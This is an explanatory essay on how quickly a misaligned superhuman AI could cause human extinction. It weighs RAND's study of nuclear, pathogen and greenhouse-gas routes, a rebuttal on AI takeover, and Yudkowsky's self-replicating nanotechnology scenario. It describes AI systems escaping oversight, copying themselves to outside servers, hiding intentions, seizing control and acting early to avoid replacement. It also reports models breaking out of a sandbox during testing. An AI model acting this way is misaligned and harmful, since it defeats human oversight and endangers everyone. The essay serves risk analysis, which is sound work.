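# How Quickly a Misaligned Superhuman AI Could Physically Cause Human Extinction

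## What the question asks and why it is disputed

Some AI researchers think that an AI far more capable than people could kill every human within a few years of its arrival. Others think that the physical work would take decades, or that the attempt would fail. The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on the 8th and gave his reasons on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that "it could kill us all by ...".

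Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that an AI well beyond human ability pursues the goals its developers intend. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also reports that Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about a future system arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

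Coxon's post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Klare's *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026) recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders urged President Trump to seek an agreement with China banning superintelligent AI, and that Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax". Critics accused the AI companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations. That charge fits Coxon badly because he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, as Forlini (2026) points out in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. Forlini criticized the post for being vague and offering no proof.

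Many people wanted to know how AI would cause human extinction. Axios asked, "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia, took up the same question in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. Coxon conceded that he needed to get better at explaining this and that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. In the same story, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismissed the arguments as "sci-fi". People in policy debates were asking "But how?" before the uproar, so Critch and Tsimerman (2025) set out a series of scenarios in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*.

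People usually answer this question by naming a method, such as an engineered disease, a nuclear war, or a cyberattack on infrastructure. That doesn't establish how long the killing would take or whether anyone would survive.

### Misaligned, superhuman, extinct

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word more broadly, for any tendency to behave against the intentions of developers, users or society. That usage already covers a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. The question of speed concerns what a misaligned AI could do once it exists, and how fast, not how likely anyone is to build one.

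A superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it cannot run a laboratory or plan a supply chain. The essay *the simple case for ai catastrophe in four steps* attributes much the same standard to the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta AI, all of whom have named human-level or superhuman AI as their goal.

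Extinction is the death of every human, but public debate conflates it with other outcomes. According to Axios, some people who talk of "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. A takeover, in which an AI gains control that humans cannot reverse, need not kill anybody. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who later joined its board, distinguished takeover from extinction. He expected that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without better alignment, and wrote that in that case "most people could die". In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that the risk of takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, which is not an estimate of the risk of extinction.

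Killing almost everyone could still leave many people alive. The world has about eight billion people, so an attack that killed 99% of them would leave 80 million, more than the population of France, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, so some of their scenarios could end with many survivors. RAND, an American research institute, used a stricter standard in its study of the subject. One of its researchers wrote in Scientific American that the team was interested only in a complete wipeout of the species.

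### When the clock starts

The forecasts that alarmed people in September 2026 all count from the date they were made. Coxon's deadline was the end of the decade, and Hubinger's window ends in 2036. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has spoken of a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, according to The Conversation. He has also said that any such probability is a wild guess. The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no.

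Each of these windows covers both the time until a superhuman AI exists and the time it then takes to kill everyone. If extinction came at the end of Hubinger's decade, an AI that appeared in late 2027 would have taken almost nine years to cause it, and one that appeared in 2034 would have taken about two. Someone can therefore accept Hubinger's 10% estimate without having a view on how quickly the AI would kill everyone.

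Measuring the time from the first misaligned act would not help, because AI systems in 2026 have already committed such acts. In July OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Klare treats the episode as evidence that AI will pursue interests of its own, but that is a large conclusion to draw from models that OpenAI had assigned cyberattack exercises. Still, OpenAI had meant the models to stay inside the sandbox, so the break-in was misaligned at least in the loose sense that it went against the developer's intentions. Anthropic has also said that its models got into the systems of three real organisations during testing, according to Fox Business.

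These systems are still not superhuman across the board. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. This evidence stops at December 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in. The report also found that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a pace that would more than triple it in a year. The details are therefore dated, but the broad conclusion has held up better, and people who are very worried share it. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. In November, Christiano gave superintelligence a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development did not slow, but he was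 talking about something that did not yet exist.

An estimate can also start the clock too late, at the moment of attack. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and by 2029 fleets of robots mine and manufacture enough to produce more robots. A robotics company at war with governments later releases lethal pathogens from drones, and most humans die in the months that follow. Starting the clock at the drone release would leave out the years of building that let the machines survive the attack.

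It makes sense to measure the time to extinction from the arrival of the first system that is both misaligned and superhuman. That time could be shorter if the system arrives later, because companies keep building robots, power plants and automated laboratories for ordinary commercial reasons. Much of what an AI arriving in 2027 would have to build may already exist for one arriving in 2040.

### Five things that take time

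From that starting point, an AI that is to cause extinction and outlast it has five things to do:

1. Gain freedom to act. The AI gets to where people can no longer correct it or switch it off.
2. Acquire the means. It obtains whatever will do the killing, such as a pathogen and a laboratory to make it, control of power grids, or armed robots.
3. Carry out the first mass killing.
4. Kill the survivors, meaning everyone the first attack leaves alive, including people in remote places and people who have had time to hide.
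5. Become able to run without people. A self-sufficient AI has enough machines and industry to keep running and growing if every human died.

A misaligned AI has to escape human control before it can attack people physically. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that by the time an AI is piloting robots to shoot people, it has already done many things it was not supposed to do. If humans were still checking its actions and able to correct it, they would have had plenty of chances to stop it. Shulman therefore puts heavy weight on cyberattacks, which need no robots. The AI might copy itself to computers outside its developers' control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models of 2025 could not do this reliably because they had trouble with steps such as the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In one laboratory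 study, however, a model was given files that researchers presented as its own, and it copied them to new servers. People might also give an AI much of this freedom themselves, by granting it wide permissions in a data centre or on a power grid. It would then have fewer restrictions to escape, and this stage could be short.

Walsh's main objection is that the doomsday stories confuse intelligence with power. In the best-known story, an AI built to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Walsh replies that the factories would need planning permission, interest groups would go to court, and activists would block the bulldozers. This is a good point against an AI that builds openly and obeys the law. It is much weaker against one that has already taken over, or one whose factories people welcome because they are profitable. Even in those cases, construction would still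 take time because concrete has to set and ore has to be mined.

The items above need not happen in the order they are numbered, and the last is the most likely to happen out of order. AI runs on chips, electricity and maintenance, all of which people still supply, so an AI that killed everyone in its first year would soon stop running. If its goals require it to exist afterwards, it must be able to run without people before it begins the mass killing.

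This ordering can change the total time enormously. In an invented example, an AI needs three months to gain freedom, a year to prepare a weapon, a month for the first attack and two years to find the survivors. If it doesn't need to survive without humans, it finishes in three years and four months. If it does, it must become self-sufficient before it attacks. If that takes ten years from the AI's arrival, it can plot and prepare the weapon in the meantime, but the total rises to a little over twelve years. The total would be about four years if self-sufficiency took two, and about thirty-two if it took thirty. In all three cases the weapon is ready before the industry the AI needs to sustain itself, so building that industry is the bottleneck that determines when the AI can attack.

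An AI could break the rule in several ways. It might have a goal that it can complete before the power fails, or one that does not depend on its own survival. It might overestimate how ready its machines are, attack too soon, and not survive the attack itself. It might kill most people early but spare enough workers to keep the power stations running, which would delay extinction until machines could replace those workers. An AI that expected its developers to replace it with a newer model might also act early despite poor odds, because it would have no chance later. So the rule describes a competent AI that plans for a long future and has the time to do so. Most of the warnings are about an AI of this kind, but other kinds are dangerous too.

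Some argue that extinction could take only years, because a superhuman AI could compress decades of research into months and direct robots and factories to build more of both, so that it could do without people soon after it arrived. Others argue that it would take decades, because mines, power plants and chip factories take a long time to build however capable the AI is, the AI would depend on human workers until it had enough of these facilities, and the last survivors would be very hard to find.

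## RAND's study of nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases

In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tried to refute it by finding one convincing scenario. Vermeer explains in his Scientific American essay *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

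The RAND researchers examined how an AI might exploit three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to humanity: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not determine whether engineered diseases posed a likely extinction risk, but they did not rule it out. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling the mass production of very strong greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, though they said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

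The hypothesis therefore survived partly because it included the word "conclusively". A scenario that might kill everyone doesn't refute it if nobody can confirm the steps. This makes the study weak evidence that extinction is impossible, and Vermeer doesn't claim that it is. He thinks causing extinction would be very hard for an AI, but he doesn't consider the idea absurd. The study is more useful as a list of the obstacles an AI would face. Vermeer's essay doesn't estimate how long they would take to overcome, so any estimate of speed has to draw on other evidence.

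### Why 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors

Nine countries held an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, including about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use, according to SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks the world's weapons. The RAND team considered three ways an AI might cause these warheads to be used: a government might give the AI a part in launch decisions, the AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might seize control of nuclear systems.

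Vermeer concludes that even if an AI fired every nuclear weapon, the explosions could not reach everyone directly. There is about one warhead for every 650,000 people, and many people live in villages and small towns far from likely targets. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the planet's usable farmland. If nuclear weapons were to kill everyone, most deaths would have to come from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight for years and crops fail around the world.

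The smoke's effect depends on how high it rises. Rain and other processes clear it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but it can stay for years in the stratosphere, above the weather. The largest war modelled in a 2022 study lasted a week, involved 4,400 weapons and sent 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. It would kill 360 million people directly and more than five billion by starvation, according to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*. Those are among the worst published estimates, and between two and three billion people would still survive.

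An AI bent on extinction could use more than 4,400 weapons. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) suggests it is more realistic to expect military planners to fire about half their arsenal than all of it, but that reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker with no interest in what happens afterwards. Twice the soot would not necessarily do twice the damage, however. The report notes that the effect may level off once the smoke is thick enough, since smoke cannot block light that other smoke has already blocked.

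Scientists disagree about whether so much soot would reach the stratosphere. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) finds that researchers at universities and civilian laboratories mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. If the doubters are right, RAND's conclusion is even more secure; otherwise, it depends on how people would fare in a famine worse than any yet modelled.

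Vermeer also says that an AI could not produce as much ash as the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, even by burning the places with the most fuel. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of possible causes of extinction, reports that experts disagree about whether anyone would survive a repeat of that impact. If some people would, a smaller quantity of ash should leave survivors too, but if nobody would, a smaller quantity might also be enough to kill everyone.

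Geography is a better reason to expect survivors. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on which places could best withstand global catastrophes, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. They found that Australia was resilient to the widest range of catastrophes, though no place was resilient to all of them. Isolation and local food production both help. But most of this literature is about wars between countries, and an AI trying to kill everyone would have good reason to target Australia. That would leave it fewer warheads for the northern cities whose fires were supposed to block sunlight.

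ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. So this method kills quickly only at the beginning. Hundreds of millions of people could die in a week, and billions more could die of famine over the next few years. By then the attacker would have used up its warheads, and a large population would still be alive.

### The arithmetic of the last survivors

Pathogens can help an attacker because they replicate themselves, but one that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer puts the minimum population that could eventually revive the species at a few thousand. To leave only 4,000 survivors, a pathogen would have to kill about 99.99995% of people, or all but one in every two million.

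The minimum is itself a rough estimate. Conservation biologists have a rule of thumb that an animal population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid the worst short-term effects of inbreeding, and at least 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt over the long term. *Spatio-Temporal Changes in Effective Population Size*, a study of otters in Britain, notes that some would double both numbers. Effective size measures how fast a population loses genetic variety, and it is usually well below the number of living animals. An effective size of 500 to 1,000 is therefore roughly consistent with Vermeer's few thousand people, although the rule was not derived from humans.

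Where the survivors live matters as much as how many there are. If everyone caught the disease and one person in ten thousand recovered, a city of a million would have a hundred survivors and most villages would have none. Those people would have to find one another, and many would die first of hunger, injuries or other illnesses. But the 800,000 survivors could instead be people the disease never reached, living in island or mountain communities with their families, boats and fields intact. Their prospects would be much better. The RAND team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world rapidly. For the attacker, they saw the difficulty as reaching the communities that would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening.

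RAND also considered attacks that combine several methods. A disease might not have to be more than 99% lethal if the attacker followed it with nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres. A small, scattered population is also far more vulnerable to the next disaster, whether or not an AI causes it, so people could survive the attack but die out later.

However, the survivors of an attack could take a very long time to die out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between losing the ability to reproduce as a species and having died out. If an attack left forty people, including some small children, the species might be doomed, but the last of them could still be alive eighty years later. An AI that wanted humans to disappear eventually could stop when a few thousand remained and hope that they died out. To cause extinction within a few years,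 it would have to find and kill those few thousand as well.

### How long greenhouse gases would take

The RAND team did not think ordinary climate change could kill everyone, even if an AI made it worse, because people would move to cooler places and, if needed, to the poles. Other researchers whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites also consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, though some complain that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases.

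Carbon dioxide, however, is a weak greenhouse gas for its weight. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat per tonne, partly because they absorb heat at wavelengths that the air would otherwise let escape into space. They also stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave people nowhere habitable on Earth. That is about 1% of the weight of carbon dioxide that people emit each year, which is around forty billion tonnes.

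Vermeer doesn't say how hot the planet would become, which is hard to estimate precisely. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the likely range as 2.5 to 4°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. If the gases had the heating effect of four doublings, they would eventually warm the planet by 10 to 16°C. In one model, a type of low cloud also breaks up at about three times today's level of carbon dioxide, which adds another 8°C. The amount of gas needed to make the poles uninhabitable could therefore be well above or below Vermeer's figure.

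Making the gas would take a long time unless the AI had an enormous industry. Vermeer points out that the total is less than the mass of plastic that people produce in a year, which is a little over 400 million tonnes. But the plastics industry is one of the largest in the world and took decades to grow to that size. If the attack needed 300 million tonnes, an industry with the same output as plastics could make it in about nine months. With a tenth of that output it would take about seven and a half years, and with a hundredth, about seventy-five. Building the factories would take additional time.

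Then the planet has to heat up, which takes time because the oceans store a huge amount of heat and change temperature slowly. The National Academies committee describes the same lag for cooling after a nuclear war, when the land would cool quickly and changes in the oceans could persist for decades after the smoke had cleared. In simple climate models, a sudden jump in greenhouse gases produces very roughly half of the eventual surface warming within about ten years, and the rest arrives over centuries as the deep ocean warms. Harvests would fail and billions of people might die early on, but the survivors would be in the coldest places, which would become unbearable last. An attacker could shorten the wait by releasing more gas, but manufacturing it would take longer.

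These numbers are crude, but the total is hard to get much below ten or twenty years, even if the factories already exist, and it could easily be a century. That makes greenhouse gases the slowest of the three means, though they are the only one RAND called a true extinction threat. RAND says the AI would have to hide its intentions, its actions and their effects, but people could notice an operation this large because it would involve suppliers, power companies and a great deal of shipping. Governments that found out after the release might still try to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight away.

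### The four things an AI would need

Vermeer lists four requirements, and his team concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail:

1. It would have to set itself the objective of causing extinction.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
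4. It would have to keep going without people to support it.

The requirement that the AI have extinction as its objective looks like the easiest of these to dispute. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes an AI that treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets around it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes. People die because the AI is indifferent to whether they live, not because it set out to cause extinction. RAND's requirement makes more sense for the means it studied, since it is hard to imagine an AI tracking down and infecting the last island communities as a side effect of pursuing something else.

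The AI's ability to keep running without people matters most for how quickly it could cause extinction. Vermeer argues that it would need this ability because the first attack would not kill everyone, so it would have to act again after society had begun to collapse. In one RAND scenario, drones spray a virus on populations. Once enough people had died, the power stations and data centres would almost certainly stop working, and the AI would stop with them. A speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind optimistic and pessimistic views of AI, goes further and expects AI to become superintelligent before it can maintain itself, so that a collapse of civilisation would end the AI but leave some humans alive.

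This is a strong argument about diseases and bombs, because in both cases the AI still has work to do when its electricity fails. The argument depends on the AI still needing human workers, which is true in 2026 but may not stay true. RAND's three scenarios don't settle how soon machines could replace those workers.

The argument fits greenhouse gases much less well. Once released, the gases would keep heating the planet for centuries without further action. An AI could release them, lose its power supply five years later, and still cause human extinction if it had released enough. Survivors in cooled shelters would have to keep those shelters running for centuries. The RAND team seems to have partly recognized this, because the shorter list of minimum capabilities that The Sociable reports for the greenhouse gas scenario omits surviving without human maintainers, although the general list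 for all three scenarios includes it.

An AI might still need to keep running for the first years to stop governments from cooling the planet or removing the gases from the air while they still could. After that, it would need to outlast its human workers only if it cared about its own survival. If it didn't, it would not have to wait for industry to become self-sufficient, but it would have to wait for the oceans to warm.

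### The Observatory's objection

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to draw attention to such threats, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that RAND made its calculation at the wrong stage, because someone who wants power over a country seldom kills everybody in it. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argues that an AI would likewise show its strength, break resistance and take control. It could then cause extinction by any means it liked and "over any timespan".

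At the Rotterdam ratio, taking control of the whole world would kill about a million people. This is a weak estimate. It leaves out everyone who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing. Germany also had an army in the country that could occupy it after the surrender, and an AI would need robots or people working for it to do the same. Finally, the Dutch surrendered partly because they expected most of the population to live. People who believed the AI meant to kill them all would not have that reason to surrender, so the AI would have to hide its intention.

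Still, the main point is right, and several of RAND's obstacles would not apply to an AI in secure control. Such an AI would not have to hide a chemical industry. It could forbid communities to isolate themselves or, in an example from the discussion below the Observatory's article, tell some people to kill others. It would not be limited to the existing 12,187 warheads either. The world had more than 70,000 in the 1980s, and an AI that ran the factories could order more.

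A reader objected in the same discussion that this unfairly changes the question, because RAND had chosen to study techniques capable of causing extinction, and losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The objection is partly right. Each warhead would have the same effect, but the number of warheads and people's ability to flee from them would change. Sienicki and Sienicki raise a more serious difficulty. They insist that each step towards extinction needs its own argument, since people might survive a takeover and perhaps even prosper. The Observatory gives good reasons to think that an AI in control could kill everyone, but it doesn't explain how the AI would gain control of every country, and it qualifies the killing that would follow with "if desired".

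The two positions are more compatible than they sound because they concern different situations. The obstacles RAND identifies mostly apply to an AI that attacks while people can still resist, hide and investigate. Such an AI would probably leave survivors. The Observatory is considering an AI that has already taken over and would eventually kill any survivors. RAND's conclusion that causing extinction would be very hard therefore holds for the direct attacks it examined, but it is much weaker evidence that humanity would survive a takeover.

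The Observatory's reply gives little support to people who expect extinction within a few years. Its author remarks in the discussion that there is "no hurry", since an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans. Having that much time makes extinction more likely in the end, but it also removes a reason for the AI to act quickly. An AI that feared being switched off might rush, while one with nothing left to fear could keep people alive for as long as they were useful, or put off killing them for a century. It could also kill them quickly, because it could prepare openly and use the whole economy, so control alone doesn't tell us how soon extinction would come.

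The Observatory also complains that RAND never explained why a superhuman AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. Vermeer himself notes that the people most certain of doom expect the AI to use new technology, such as nanotechnology, which his team did not test.

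## Self-replicating nanotechnology

The fastest route to extinction that anyone has described in detail uses machines the size of bacteria. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know the customer is an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory. That factory builds tougher machines, which Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria" because their carbon atoms would be bonded much like those in diamond. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the world on the wind, enter people's bloodstreams, and kill everyone at once when a timer runs out.

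If such machines could exist, they would remove most of the obstacles that RAND identified. They would travel through the air, so even people on islands and in mountain villages would not be safe. Nobody would fall ill before the attack and have reason to hide. The AI would need only an order of proteins and a helper, not missiles or chemical plants. Afterwards, the same machines could build solar cells, computers and spare parts, so the AI would not need people to keep its power on. In some forecasts, nanotechnology arrives last, after robots and factories have multiplied for years, but in Yudkowsky's scenario the AI starts with it. In an earlier version, he imagined that the AI might go from protein design to nanotechnology in about a week.

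Yudkowsky offers the scenario as a lower bound on what a superhuman AI could do, since such an AI might find a better method. Proving that diamond machines are impossible would not refute his general claim, but it would remove the main example of how extinction could come within days.

### Ninety doublings

Suppose that the first machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and that each machine takes an hour to build a copy of itself. A billion tonnes is 10²⁷ times as heavy. Since 2⁹⁰ is slightly more than 10²⁷, the machines would reach a billion tonnes after about 90 doublings, or three days and 18 hours. They would weigh about 35 grams in total after 45 hours and about a tonne after 60, so almost all the mass would be added in the last 30 hours.

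A doubling time of one hour is conceivable, since the fastest bacteria divide every fifteen to twenty minutes in good conditions. The total time rises in proportion to the doubling time. At one doubling a day the machines would need three months, and at one a month, seven and a half years. The size of the first batch matters much less. Starting with a gram would save forty doublings, which is less than two days at the hourly rate. So most of the uncertainty is about how long the first working machine would take to make, and whether its copies could keep doubling outdoors.

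### Energy, materials and heat

Self-replicating machines could not keep doubling for long without running short of some resource, and *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines what would slow them down. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, used "ecophagy" to mean the consumption of the living world by machines that turn it into more machines. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing else limited them, its descendants could consume all life on Earth in about two hours.

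Heat makes that practically impossible. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in two kilograms of petrol. If the machines consumed the second half of the living world in about twelve days, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water. If they kept the warming to about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about twenty months. To stay hidden from heat monitoring, they would need many years.

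These figures are often relevant to "grey goo" scenarios, in which machines eat everything, but an AI could kill people without consuming the biosphere. A billion tonnes of machines would weigh only about a five-thousandth as much as all living things. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, building them would release about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in ten minutes. This heat would hardly slow the machines' replication, and satellites might not detect it.

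Raw materials are a harder problem. The nanomachine designs that Freitas examined contained eight elements, and sulphur was so scarce in living things and rocks that waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Yudkowsky's machines have even fewer elements available, because they take everything from the air, which mostly supplies carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. One of the designs was 91% these four elements by weight, but two others were less than 40%, with silicon making up most of the rest. Freitas thought a replicator made almost entirely of the four would be very difficult to build, though possible in theory. Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, called even the possibility "pretty questionable".

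If self-replicating nanotechnology is possible, the results would be close to Yudkowsky's story. Freitas calculated that a machine about half a micrometre across, most of it a graphite shield against ultraviolet light, could gather enough carbon and sunlight to reproduce in about 46 minutes. In two days, one machine would produce enough copies to block out the sun, with a total mass of around 370 million tonnes. Instruments that measure sunlight could detect them when they blocked 1% of it, about three and a half hours before the sky went dark.

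Freitas still concluded that vigilant monitoring would give enough warning, but he assumed that defenders would have their own nanomachines, such as an 88,000-tonne fleet to sweep the air with microscopic nets. Nobody has such a fleet in 2026, so a few hours' warning would be of little use.

The two-day figure leaves out the time the machines would need to spread. Freitas estimated that a swarm released in one place and carried at normal wind speeds would take about a month to cover the planet, although 10,000 release sites would cut that to six hours. The one-month estimate may be too low for machines that only drift, because air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres. Yudkowsky suggests that his machines might join into miniature rockets or jets and ride the jet stream. This would help them spread faster, but the AI would also have to design these vehicles.

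The replicators would then have to kill people, and Freitas's estimates for this step are less favourable to the attacker. He imagined machines that drill through tissue. About 42 grams of them could kill a person in a second, but a milligram would take sixty years. When the sky went dark, the air would hold less than a tenth of a milligram per cubic metre, so someone breathing normally would take in about a milligram a day. Fast copying alone would therefore not be enough to kill everyone at once. The machines would also have to multiply inside people without causing symptoms, or use something far deadlier than drilling, such as a poison. Neither is obviously impossible.

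### Drexler and Smalley

The idea of building things by placing molecules mechanically comes largely from the engineer Eric Drexler. His 1992 book *Nanosystems* described desktop factories whose conveyors and positioning devices would press reactive molecules together at the right spot. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas until they happen to collide in the right way. Drexler argued that controlling their positions would prevent most unwanted reactions and allow about a million operations a second at each site. Such a factory could make many products, including another factory.

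Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. He objected that a machine could not control all the atoms in a reaction because its "fingers" would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers and would instead hold whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Their letters appear in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003).

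Smalley then raised a better objection. Enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells, control reactions precisely by surrounding the molecules with many carefully arranged atoms. But known enzymes work in water, and Smalley pointed out that biology cannot make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors without enzymes, and that positioning the ingredients would give them more control. This is reasonable, but his argument was theoretical, and nobody at the time could point to a machine that worked this way. In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together will make something happen, but usually not the reaction you want. He had seen no convincing argument that a dry machine could reliably perform more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

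A common reply to Smalley is that living cells already prove self-replication is possible. Zyvex Labs, which works on atomically precise manufacturing, describes bacteria as self-replicating "manufacturing plants". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections apply to mechanical chemistry, not to self-replication. This is correct. Physics does not forbid tiny machines that copy themselves, and algae do so using sunlight and carbon dioxide.

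But cells are weak evidence for Yudkowsky's machine. Cells need water and minerals as well as air, and other organisms eat them. In parts of the open ocean, a lack of iron limits the growth of plankton. A machine made of diamond might escape some of these constraints, but then cells are no longer evidence that it can be built. Yudkowsky's AI starts with proteins in a beaker, which is close to biology, and ends with diamond machines in the open air, and the disputed chemistry is in the steps between the two.

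Drexler's plans only partly support the scenario. He proposed starting with self-assembling molecules in liquid and using them to build more capable machines, much as Yudkowsky's AI does, but he said this would take a coordinated engineering effort in several stages. He also told Smalley that his factories would contain no roaming swarms of nanobots. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* notes that more recent studies, including one Drexler co-wrote in 2004, emphasise the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic machines that replicate. A desktop factory can be supplied with the power and purified chemicals that a machine in the jet stream would have to collect from its surroundings.

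The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) found that Drexler's arguments used accepted scientific knowledge, but that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the machines he described would be. It also explained that even if copying errors are rare at each step, a machine with enough parts will almost certainly contain a fault unless something corrects them. The report recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

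### From diamond to silicon

In the early 2000s, Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle founded a collaboration to build a nanofactory, which they hoped to have on the market by 2030. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale, reviewed their progress in 2023 and found that nearly all of it was theoretical. The collaborators had designed a tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but their simulations gave conflicting results about whether it would work. In one, the version with germanium atoms at its tip deposited the carbon in only one attempt out of five, while in a later, more elaborate simulation it succeeded every time.

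Only one experimental team joined them, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months it had only a few blurry images of a diamond surface, and it gave up on diamond. The microscope's tip had to stay atomically sharp, but diamond is so hard that touching it ruined the tip. The team then had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. The calculations about carbon tools had not covered this problem. The team had more success after switching to silicon, but it did not place any carbon. titotal guessed that at the current rate of research nanofactories would take at least sixty years, if they ever arrived.

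Progress since then has been faster than that guess might suggest. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen spots on silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*). Their co-authors include Freitas and Merkle. Each of their tools is a cage-shaped molecule with a germanium atom at the top, which holds two carbon atoms. The team lowers a flat silicon chip onto the tool until the carbon bonds to the chip, and the carbon usually stays there when the chip moves away.

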